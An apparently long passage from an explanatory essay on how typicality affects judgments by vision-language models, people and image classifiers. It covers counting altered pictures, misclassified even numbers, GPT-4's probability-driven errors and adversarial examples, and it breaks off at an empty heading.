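*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) covers far more kinds of things and mostly keeps the numbers small, so that counting itself should be easy. The researchers used an image generator to make 554 pairs of pictures and checked every pair by hand. Each pair shows something with its usual number of parts and then with a different number, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. The questions offer four numbers to choose from, including the usual count and the correct one, because vision-language models tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions.

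Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though they saw each picture for only a few seconds. The human scores come from a majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. The models chose the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures. These answers made up 77% of their errors, compared with about a third if they had picked wrong options at random.

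A simple calculation helps to interpret the gap. Suppose a model gives the usual answer without counting a share p of the time, and otherwise counts correctly with probability c. The usual answer is right for every normal picture and wrong for every altered one, so

accuracy on normal pictures = p + (1 − p)c

accuracy on altered pictures = (1 − p)c

On this account, the gap between the models' accuracy on normal pictures and on altered ones equals p, the share of cases in which they skip the counting. With the CounterCount averages, p is 0.916 − 0.495 = 0.421, and c, their accuracy when they do count, is 0.495 / 0.579, or about 0.85. The calculation assumes that counting is as easy in altered pictures as in normal ones. That can't be quite true, because the models gave the usual answer for only 39.1% of the altered pictures, slightly less than p, so a few points of the gap must have another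 cause.

Accuracy on altered pictures was also lower for larger counts, falling from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on normal pictures showed no such decline, presumably because a model can answer that a spider has eight legs without counting them.

When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words such as "parrot" in the question with general ones such as "animal", accuracy and the share of usual answers stayed nearly the same. Recognising the parrot in the picture therefore seems to be enough to prompt the usual answer, even without the word in the question. A name in the picture can still add to the effect. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on their altered pictures, for example "Adidas" on a logo with four stripes, counting accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points.

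### Three explanations for the usual answer

A model might say that a five-legged dog has four legs for any of these reasons:

- It misses the detail. The fifth leg never registers, so the model counts four.
- It detects the detail but answers from expectation, because its knowledge that dogs have four legs outweighs what is in the picture.
- It takes the question to be about the normal case, and reports how many legs dogs have.

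A model that overlooked the fifth leg would also answer "four", so the high share of usual answers is not conclusive. Pictures with a missing part are more informative, because a model that answers "four" for a three-legged animal has reported a leg that isn't there. In CounterCount, the models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Overlooked details alone do not easily explain this. It could partly reflect a sensible guess that the fourth leg is hidden behind the others, although the people who took the test seldom made that guess.

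#### Whether the model misses the detail

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the number of legs from the features that the models' image encoders produce, and it was right 95% of the time. The encoders therefore pass on enough information to count the legs. This doesn't prove that the rest of each model can use that information, since the classifier was trained for exactly this task.

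The medical images give more reason to suspect that models miss the detail. Mayer and colleagues found that atypical and typical images of the same body part lay close together in feature space. But they had averaged the features over each image, which can hide a small difference such as an extra finger. When they also had two models draw a box around every structure being counted, the gap between typical and atypical images remained. So the errors seem to arise before the model writes its answer, though expectation could also influence where it draws the boxes.

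In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on original pictures and on their own altered versions. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the originals and 46.7% on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. The prompts mentioned the usual answer before asking the question, which probably made the test harder. To test whether the models had missed details, the researchers also cropped and enlarged the relevant part of the picture. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but it had little effect on several open models or made them worse.

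A close-up, however, makes the detail clearer and also hides much of the subject, which weakens the expectation. Removing the background may do both as well. Alzahrani and colleagues separated the two effects by blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which stayed as sharp as before. Accuracy on altered pictures still rose by 4.3 points. Since the models had no better view of the parts, the gain suggests that recognising the subject had caused some of the errors. The effect may be larger than 4.3 points, because a sharp leg or feather is often enough to identify the animal.

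The researchers also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of the input contributes to a model's next step. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, it gave the counted parts 35% more attention than when it was wrong. For Gemma-3-4B the difference was 20%. To test whether this mattered, they increased the attention to those parts by changing the score z from which the model calculates each weight:

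new score = z + log α

The model exponentiates these scores and rescales them to add up to 1, so adding log α multiplies a part's weight by α before the rescaling. Setting α to 2 or 3 in selected parts of the network raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.3 points. The models received no new information, so they had evidently not been using all the information they already had. The gain is an upper estimate, because the researchers tried 12 settings and reported the best one for each model.

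#### Whether the model misreads the question

Changing the prompt from "How many legs does this animal have?" to "Count the legs of this animal" makes little difference, although the first could be about the species and the second is harder to take that way. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen-3B, on 197 matched pairs of normal and altered pictures from the set that Vo and colleagues built. When asked how many, the model was right about 138 of the normal pictures, and it gave the same answer about the altered version in 131 of those cases. When asked to count, it kept its answer in 120 of 132 cases.

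Explicit instructions help only slightly. According to an earlier version of *Vision Language Models are Biased*, telling models to double-check or to rely only on the image raised counting accuracy by about 2 points. In CounterCount, warning models that some pictures were altered and telling them to "count only what you actually see" raised average accuracy from 49.5% to 53.8%. People did equally well with and without the warning. In the anatomy test, a similar warning about rare cases raised most models' accuracy on atypical images by 4 to 14 points, but lowered one model's by 6. If misreading the question were the main problem, these instructions should have removed most of the gap.

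Models can also tell the two kinds of question apart, at least for colour. In the experiment with blue strawberries, they made most of their mistakes on questions about strawberries in general, not the one in the picture.

#### What worked examples reveal

Examples help some models much more than instructions do. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, showed models up to 32 pictures with questions and correct answers before asking about a new one. Where possible, half the examples were normal and half altered, and every possible answer appeared equally often. The five tasks concerned animals' legs and colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces, and objects' relative positions.

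With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on the altered pictures and 2.9 on the normal ones. A 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the altered pictures but lost 1.6 on the normal ones. The examples did not retrain the models, so both must already have been able to detect many of the details they had got wrong. The smaller versions gained less. Their answers hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the labels on the examples, so they seem to have learned little from the examples beyond the format.

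The examples make clear that the question is about the picture, and they also show the model that unusual pictures are common in this test. They are therefore good evidence against missed details as the main cause, but they cannot show whether the model was relying on expectation or misreading the question. On the counting task, accuracy on normal pictures fell by 6 to 7 points in the two larger models, which would make sense if the examples had partly replaced one expectation with another.

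Vo and colleagues had found that examples did not help, and some models' outputs included doubts about whether the examples were valid. The two studies used different models and different sets of examples, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

The most direct evidence that expectation contributes to these errors comes from the anatomy test. When a prompt wrongly led models to expect atypical anatomy, they did worse on the typical images than on the atypical ones. Only the expectation had changed, since the images were the same as before. Deference to the user may explain part of this effect, but an inability to detect the details does not easily explain it.

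Expectation therefore seems to cause much of the gap when the altered part is large and the counts are low. Missed details probably matter more in medical scans and at higher counts. Misreading the question seems to contribute less.

### How much of the gap remains

Some newer models do much better on the pictures from *Vision Language Models are Biased*. ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, an undated announcement of the company's own models, compares scores on that test with scores on CountBench, a test of ordinary counting:

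| Model | Altered pictures (%) | Ordinary counting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 | 90.3 |

ByteDance does not say which questions it used or how it scored the answers, so the 77.4% is not strictly comparable with the earlier average of 17%. The differences between the models are still striking, since all four count well in ordinary pictures.

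CounterCount includes models from the summer of 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the altered pictures than both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

The researchers had turned off reasoning, the intermediate text many models produce before answering, so these scores may understate what the models can do in normal use. Turning it on for four of the open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of only 3.8 points. On the anatomy test, more reasoning changed the scores of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on atypical images by no more than 4 points. On the earlier set of altered pictures, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then declined.

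In mid-2026, the average gap on CounterCount was still 42 points without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 49. There seem to be no scores on altered pictures for the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, so the size of their gap is unknown. They do well on ordinary images. Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon an average of 89.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 86.5% on five general tasks, including counting. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90% on ordinary counting and 21% on altered pictures, so good results on general tasks do not show that the gap has closed.

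### Typical pictures that score too well

Expectations about typical members of a category can also distort judgments of whether a picture fits a description. Researchers who build image generators rely on such judgments, and they often use automatic metrics because asking people is slow and expensive. These metrics are programs that score how well a picture matches the text it was made from.

Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether these metrics favour typical but incorrect pictures. In one example, the text describes a pond with an animal beside it and a single small branch behind. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. The researchers based the animal and object pairs on psychologists' studies of typicality, so typicality here describes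 the kind of animal or object, not the individual picture. A third set of pairs concerned social stereotypes.

A metric passes if it gives the correct picture the higher score. These are the pass rates, in per cent, with the majority choice among human judges for comparison:

| Judge | Animals | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 82 |
| CLIPScore | 25 | 32 |
| HPSv2, trained on people's preferences | 25 | 38 |
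| ImageReward, trained on people's preferences | 52 | 62 |
| VQAScore, based on answering questions | 51 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 54 |

Picture quality probably doesn't explain the failures. Two automatic measures of quality gave the correct and incorrect pictures nearly identical averages.

A metric that ignored the branch and favoured neither cats nor cockroaches would pass about half the time. CLIPScore passes only 25% of the time, so something must make it favour the wrong picture, and typicality is the obvious candidate. CLIPScore compares the embeddings of the picture and the text, and the embedding of "animal" may well be closer to those of cat pictures than to those of cockroach pictures, much as "bird" fits robins better than penguins. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret, because a pass rate near 50% could mean that typicality affects its scores, that it often misses the detail,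 or that it gives both pictures the same score, which counts as a failure.

Roy and colleagues also trained their own metric, ProtoScore, to give the correct picture the higher score. They built it on Qwen3-VL-4B, which had passed only 27% of the animal tests and 32% of the object tests. ProtoScore passed 95% and 98%. But in both training and testing, the correct picture always shows the less typical animal or object. A metric could therefore pass by scoring cockroaches above cats, without checking the branch. ProtoScore seems likely to use this shortcut, since people passed only 82% of the object tests. A better test would include pairs in which the typical picture is the correct one.

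## Even numbers and triangles: concepts with exact definitions

An even number is any whole number that 2 divides exactly, so it ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. No short definition like this settles what counts as a dog. The category of even numbers has no borderline items, and nobody can dispute which labels are correct. If people or machines still do worse on its poor examples, the reason can't be faulty labels or vague membership.

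### Better and worse even numbers

In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) repeated two of Rosch's typicality experiments with four categories that seem to have exact definitions: odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures. For comparison, they included sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables. People gave graded ratings in all eight categories, rating 8 a better even number than 34, for example. In both kinds of category, people were also faster to confirm that an item belonged if it was rated highly typical.

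In a third experiment, the researchers asked new participants whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. All of them said that being an even number is all or nothing, and many said the same of fruit, according to Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*. The same people then still rated some even numbers as better examples than others.

Many psychologists had taken graded typicality ratings and faster answers for typical examples as signs that people store a category as a prototype and have no definition of it. Even numbers produce both effects, although people know the definition. Typicality ratings therefore can't show which kind of concept someone has, and fruit may still have no definition.

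Laurence and Margolis think Armstrong and colleagues may have gone too far in rejecting the ratings as evidence of prototypes. People might have both a prototype of an even number and the rule. The prototype would consist of signs that usually indicate membership, and people can use such signs without believing that they decide membership. Grey hair is a sign that a woman is a grandmother, but people know that some grandmothers have no grey hair. On this reading, the ratings reveal a prototype, but not a belief that some numbers are only partly even.

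Armstrong and colleagues outlined a similar "dual theory", in which a concept has a core that determines what belongs to the category and an identification procedure that quickly picks out likely members. The theory fits even numbers well, but nobody has found a definition of furniture that could serve as its core.

The differences in speed may also have a simpler cause, since 8 has one digit to read and 34 has two. Even among single digits, people classify 2, 4 and 8 faster than other even digits, and 3, 5 and 7 faster than other odd ones, according to *Measuring spontaneous and automatic processing of magnitude and parity information*. Some researchers think that people remember whether each digit is odd or even instead of working it out. If people divided by two each time, larger digits should take longer to classify, but they don't. Someone can remember one fact more readily than another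 without having a different concept of evenness.

### Mistakes by people who know the rule

People make errors on these categories as well as answering slowly. Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, asked adults to sort numbers into odd and even, decide which shapes were triangles, and judge who qualified as a grandmother. Some participants classified 798 as odd. They also often did not count scalene triangles, whose sides all have different lengths, as triangles. People made these errors with and without time pressure, at different levels of education, and even when they could state the full rule.

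The study had 13 experiments and 1,117 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Artificial Intelligence Will Have to Figure Out Which Triangles Are the ‘Trianglest’*. Thirty-five were university students, and the rest were online workers in the United States and India. Some versions spelled out the numbers in words or gave each digit its own colour, to test whether people were misreading them. Most answers were correct, but a sizeable minority of participants made errors that inattention did not explain. When Lupyan asked about the errors, only one person admitted to a slip.

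The grandmother experiments included a contest open only to grandmothers, each with the same chance of winning. Barncard (2013) reports in *Even or odd* that people still tended to think a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one newborn grandchild. Participants who thought 400 was "more even" than 798 were also more likely to treat other exact categories as matters of degree.

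These beliefs seem to conflict with the unanimous answers that Armstrong and colleagues received, but the questions were different. A person who is asked which of two numbers is more even may pick one without believing that evenness comes in degrees. For participants who did believe that it does, the errors may reflect a slightly wrong idea of the category, not just a lapse in following the rule.

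Lupyan explains the errors by similarity. Two of the three digits in 798 are odd, so people represent it as more similar to the odd numbers than 400 is. On this account, people only approximate the rule and never completely ignore irrelevant details. That people make errors even without time pressure is hard to reconcile with the dual theory, which suggests that people with enough time will consult the core. But they may not use the time they have, because a quick answer to such an easy question is usually right.

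Whether a number or shape is typical also depends on the measure. People rate equilateral triangles as highly typical, but almost every possible triangle is scalene. Walkington, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Middle School Students' and Mathematicians' Judgments of Mathematical Typicality*, asked students and mathematicians to rate numbers and shapes in two ways: how common they are in everyday life, and how likely it is that what holds for them also holds for others. The mathematicians distinguished the two and recognised that familiar objects can have special properties, while the students mostly gave similar ratings for both. An equilateral triangle is therefore a good example by the everyday measure but a poor one by the mathematical measure.

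### What a gap in accuracy can reveal

An error on 798 is ambiguous because someone who has never learned the rule could also make it. If such a person called a three-digit number even whenever most of its digits were even, they would mislabel the 125 even numbers that begin with two odd digits, such as 798, and the 100 odd numbers that begin with two even digits, such as 401. They would correctly label the other 675 of the 900 three-digit numbers.

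Now suppose that someone else knows the rule but goes by the majority of the digits one time in ten. These are the accuracies to expect, in per cent:

| Method | All numbers | Most digits point to the right answer | Most digits point to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of digits | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| Last digit, with one lapse in ten | 97.5 | 100 | 90 |
| Last digit always | 100 | 100 | 100 |

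A number is typical here if most of its digits match its category. Both imperfect methods do worse on atypical numbers, so the gap in accuracy alone doesn't show whether a person knows the rule. Accuracy on the atypical numbers is more informative, because people who haven't memorised the answers can hardly get 90% of them right without usually relying on the last digit.

Having a concept is therefore different from applying it reliably. If typical and atypical cases differ only in typicality, a performance gap between them shows that typical features affect performance, but not that the rule is unknown. A machine's method for turning information into a label can also fail to use what the machine has learned, as with CLIP and the king penguins.

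A language model that can state the definition of an even number may have learned the sentence from its training text without using it to classify numbers. Correct answers on unfamiliar, atypical cases are better evidence that it follows the rule.

### Language models on exactly defined tasks

Lupyan contrasted people with conventional computer programs, which follow such rules perfectly. A reader of the blog post *the mind is not digital computer* (2013), which discusses the study, objected that a program that learns by finding statistical patterns can fail to learn an obvious rule, even though it runs on a digital computer. Language models are programs of this kind.

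McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that a language model's training to predict the next word should leave traces even in tasks where probability ought not to matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of them with exact rules. One was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. These are some of GPT-4's results:

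| Task | Easier condition | Accuracy (%) | Harder condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probable answer | 51 | Improbable answer | 13 |
| Reversing a list of words | Probable answer | 97 | Improbable answer | 53 |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a word game | Common version | 42 | Rare version | 23 |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Probable input | 21 | Improbable input | 11 |

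The two measures here, the probability of a text and the frequency of a task, are closer to training typicality than to rated typicality. The researchers also chose tasks they expected the models to struggle with, so the low scores do not measure how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use.

Individual mistakes show the same tendency. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string but also answered 30 for a string of 29, a number that occurs much less often in text. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. In shift ciphers, a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded a sentence perfectly with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

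That answer is fluent English, which suggests how probability can influence a task with only one right answer. Suppose a model follows the cipher's rule imprecisely, so that the coded letters favour the correct word over a rival by only 20 to 1. If the rival is five times as common in such sentences, the correct word is still favoured by 4 to 1. If the rival is 100 times as common, the rival is favoured by 5 to 1. A model that followed the rule perfectly would rule out the rival, however common it was.

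By the same reasoning, some of the correct answers may have been partly guesses. A model can guess the rest of a probable sentence after decoding part of it, but it has to decode nearly all of an improbable one. The 13% is therefore a better guide than the 51% to how reliably GPT-4 followed the rule, and it suggests that GPT-4 followed it poorly.

### Step-by-step reasoning and code

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same researchers (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks. It was right 100% of the time when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time when using the second letters.

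o1 still did better when the answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Rare tasks were again harder than common ones when the researchers used more difficult examples. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1 sorted the words into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order.

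The model also tended to produce more reasoning text for improbable answers, and far more for the unusual acronyms than for the ordinary ones, although it got almost all of both right. This resembles the results for 8 and 34, where people took longer over 34, the poorer example, even though they knew the rule.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning did not remove the effect. The model may drift towards probable text as it writes out each step, or it may generate a line of reasoning because the conclusion sounds plausible. They propose running Python code as a possible remedy, but did not test it. In principle, this should work well for even numbers, because a program that divides by two and checks the remainder treats 798 exactly like 400. The model could then err only in writing the program, copying the number into it or reporting the result.

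GPT-4 and o1-preview are old models by late 2026, so these error rates reveal little about current ones.

### Newer tests

No one seems to have published a test of whether language models misclassify 798 more often than 400, or scalene triangles more often than equilateral ones. A few newer studies come close to testing this.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested, in English and Mandarin, whether language models assign higher probability to possible events than to impossible ones. Cutting bread with a saw, for example, is unusual but possible, while cutting it with butter is impossible. The models did worse when the possible event was atypical, and much worse when the impossible event involved something related to the rest of the sentence, as butter is to bread. Possible events are not an exactly defined category like the even numbers. People can usually tell whether an event like these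 is possible, but not by a rule as simple as checking the last digit.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tests a task with exact answers but does not measure typicality. Four models, including Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B, were 24 to 40 percentage points more accurate at counting lists with an even number of items than lists with an odd number. That resembles GPT-4's preference for 30 over 29, but Llama 70B did better on odd lengths. So did Gemma 9B, by 30 points, but only because it kept giving the same middling number for longer lists and was sometimes right by chance. A difference in accuracy between two kinds of item can therefore come from a response pattern unrelated to either kind.

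Wrong answers can also be partly right. *Close enough?* (2026) examined a language model's multiplication errors. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time. A random wrong digit would match 44% of the time, since only four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. The correct tens digits were split almost evenly between odd and even, so a preference for even digits can't explain the result. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most errors were instead off by one, which always changes the parity. The model had evidently worked out something about many of the digits it got wrong.

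A direct test of typicality could compare numbers with the same last digit, such as 288 and 798, and vary only the digits before it. The numbers would need to be about equally common in text, because 400 is more typical than 798 but also rounder and more familiar. Researchers could ask each model to answer immediately, after reasoning, and with code. If the accuracy gap appeared only in the immediate answers, the model would be able to apply the rule but would not always do so.

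## Typical images that are misclassified after small changes

Classifiers sometimes misclassify pictures that look ordinary. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small to see. The network GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong but people still see the same category.

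Rated typicality cannot explain this error. People can't tell the original picture from the changed one, so they would have to rate them the same, yet the network gets only the original right. Typicality may still matter for ordinary mistakes, because someone has to search for a change that fools the network, and random changes of the same size usually have little effect.

### Many small changes that add up

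Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect by simple addition. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of its n inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel, by a weight and adds up the results. If no input changes by more than ε, the total can still change by as much as

ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights. A picture has a great many pixels, so the total can change a lot even when ε is too small to notice.

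Suppose a classifier separates two classes, A and B, using 10,000 independent inputs. Each input is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0.04 in class A and −0.04 in class B. A single input barely distinguishes the classes, since it is above zero for only 51.6% of class A. The best classifier adds up all the inputs and assigns the label A if the sum is positive. For members of class A, the sum has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 100, so the classifier mislabels only about three in 100,000.

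The most typical member of class A has every input at 0.04. If each input is lowered by 0.05, a twentieth of a standard deviation, the sum falls by 500, from 400 to −100, and the classifier labels it B with 99.97% confidence. If each input instead went up or down by 0.05 at random, the changes would mostly cancel and typically move the sum by only about 5.

The altered item is still only 5 units from the average of class A, while ordinary members are about 100 units away because each differs from the average a little on all 10,000 inputs. The classifier has therefore mislabelled an item that is extremely typical, as measured by distance from that average.

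Real linear classifiers fail the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on altered ones that people could still read easily.

When a change to a picture alters the classifier's answer, the new answer is an error only if the picture's true category stays the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives when such errors can occur if the classifier's boundary and the true boundary are both linear. They can occur when the picture is closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one. They can also occur when it isn't, if the two boundaries are at a large angle to each other, because a change can then move the picture across the classifier's boundary without crossing the true one.

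### Boundaries close to ordinary pictures

Many neural networks consist of a large number of linear pieces, each covering a small region of possible inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that networks behave almost linearly around a picture. It found many pieces between a picture and its altered version, more than in a random direction, so the simple linear account is wrong for deep networks. Small changes could still add up across many pieces if the pieces slope in similar directions.

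Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far 100 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test pictures were from their networks' decision boundaries. For each picture, they found approximately the nearest point on the boundary, then the nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. In a normally trained network, the distance grew so slowly that the change needed to reach the boundary became noticeable only after more than 50 directions. An ordinary picture is therefore close to the boundary in many directions. The researchers did not compare typical pictures with atypical ones.

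According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), training produces this closeness by bending the boundary gently around the training pictures, leaving shallow dimples. An altered picture then lies just across the boundary and is a "pseudo-image", unlike any natural photograph. On this account, the change needn't contain anything characteristic of gibbons, which would explain why most such changes look like faint random noise.

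### Predictive features that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that the changes contain real information about the new label. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the labels, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern "non-robust" if it predicts the label in ordinary pictures but a small change to the picture can make it predict the wrong one.

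They tested this by training a network on pictures that all seemed to have the wrong label:

1. They trained a first network normally.
2. They gave each training picture a new target label and altered the picture slightly until the first network chose that label. A dog, for example, might become "cat" while still looking like a dog.
3. They trained a second network from scratch on the altered pictures, with the target labels as the answer key.
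4. They tested the second network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with correct labels.

In one version, they chose the target labels at random. In another, every picture of a class got the same new label, so that all dogs might become "cat". These are the second network's accuracies, in per cent, with normal training for comparison:

| Training pictures and labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
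|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, same new label for the whole class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because everything a person could see in those training pictures was paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from these visible features would call real dogs "cat" and score close to zero. The second network must have learned from the hidden patterns, which also occur in ordinary pictures.

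The first network's outputs determined how the pictures were changed, so the second network may have been copying the first. But the first network could pass on only what the small changes contained, so this explanation still requires hidden predictive patterns. In the version with random labels, a little visible information may also have leaked through. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up that obtained a small amount of accuracy from it.

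Communications of the ACM describes a related result from Carnegie Mellon University, where filtering fine detail out of pictures made networks less accurate. Networks evidently use details that people might not notice were missing.

Some adversarial examples work differently. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the relabelling result and also studied what they call adversarial bugs, which exploit a quirk of one network. To identify these bugs, they trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting values. An alteration that barely affects the other networks' answers probably contains little real information about the new label.

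Crawford and colleagues also cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the altered pictures slightly. Ordinary adversarial examples still kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but 86% of those designed not to fool the other networks went back to the correct label. Bugs were common when the permitted changes were very small, while larger changes mostly used predictive features. A tiny change that fools a network may therefore be no evidence of what the network has learned about a category.

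### What hidden features mean for concepts

Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial examples show that classifiers haven't learned the concepts behind their labels. They compared a classifier to a Potemkin village, an impressive false front, because it works on ordinary data but fails elsewhere. Ilyas and colleagues replied, in effect, that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well.

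Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this dispute to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every green emerald examined before that time is also grue, so we can't decide from the observations alone which description to extend to future emeralds. Similarly, a panda's visible form and the hidden pattern occur together in ordinary photographs, and only altered ones contain one without the other. High accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't determine which one a network should follow.

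The philosopher W. V. Quine answered Goodman by arguing that people evolved to find green things alike because noticing this helped their ancestors survive, which gives us some reason to trust our sense of similarity. But Quine also expected mature sciences to outgrow that sense. Buckner concludes that a feature isn't wrong just because people can't see it. Many birds, for example, have an additional type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people.

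A predictive feature can also be an artefact, a pattern that the method of observation helps to create. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light in a photograph came from, but it isn't an object in the scene. Buckner suggests checking whether very different networks find the same feature and whether changing the feature has effects in the world. Until someone does this, we can conclude from the relabelling experiment that the hidden features are useful, but not that they belong to the animals.

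Changing a panda's hidden pattern doesn't turn it into a gibbon, and neither does dyeing its fur, which people use to recognise pandas. In this respect, the hidden pattern is much like a typical feature. People can still recognise the altered panda but the network misclassifies it, which is good evidence that the network relies on features that membership doesn't require, at least when the error isn't due to a bug. However, people don't use hidden patterns to judge typicality, and the network may also have learned about the panda's visible form.

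### Guessing the machine's label

The gap between people and machines would be smaller if people could see why the machine gave its label. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments with 1,800 online participants. In most experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were "fooling images" rather than altered photographs. Fooling images are meaningless patterns that a network confidently classifies as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel".

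In every experiment, most participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A classifier has to choose a label, so its output cannot reflect this distinction.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the share of participants above chance exaggerates the agreement. When there were 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, a participant who matched the machine on two pictures counted as agreeing with it. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed with the machine. None of the 335 participants in these two experiments matched it on half of the pictures. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average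 agreement:

| Pictures | Choices | Average agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns, random wrong label | 2 | 74 | 50 |
| Fooling patterns, machine's second choice as the wrong label | 2 | 62 | 50 |
| Fooling patterns, all labels shown | 48 | 10 | 2 |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29 | 12.5 |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16 | 11 |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73 | 50 |
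| Computer-generated objects with an altered surface | 2 | 60 | 50 |

Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments of their own. In one, participants chose among four labels for each of ten fooling patterns. They picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the others also suited the pattern. Chance was 25%. For an orange curve that the machine labelled "volcano", the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The researchers chose these alternatives by their own judgment to make the task hard, but the network had all 1,000 labels to choose from and was still more than 99% confident. People seem to have guessed from rough similarities of colour and shape, which narrow down the options without singling out one answer.

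Only the last three rows of the table cover altered images of recognisable objects, and the changes in them were often visible. A patch in the corner of a photograph sometimes looked like a miniature version of the object that the machine wrongly reported. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They attributed this partly to the limits of eyesight, since the change may be too small for a screen to display. Dujmović and colleagues replied that changes of colour or pose, which people see clearly, can also fool networks.

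Small changes can somewhat affect people too. Dujmović and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw altered pictures for about 70 milliseconds. The participants became slightly more likely to give the intended wrong answer, but their accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points.

### Typical of the wrong class

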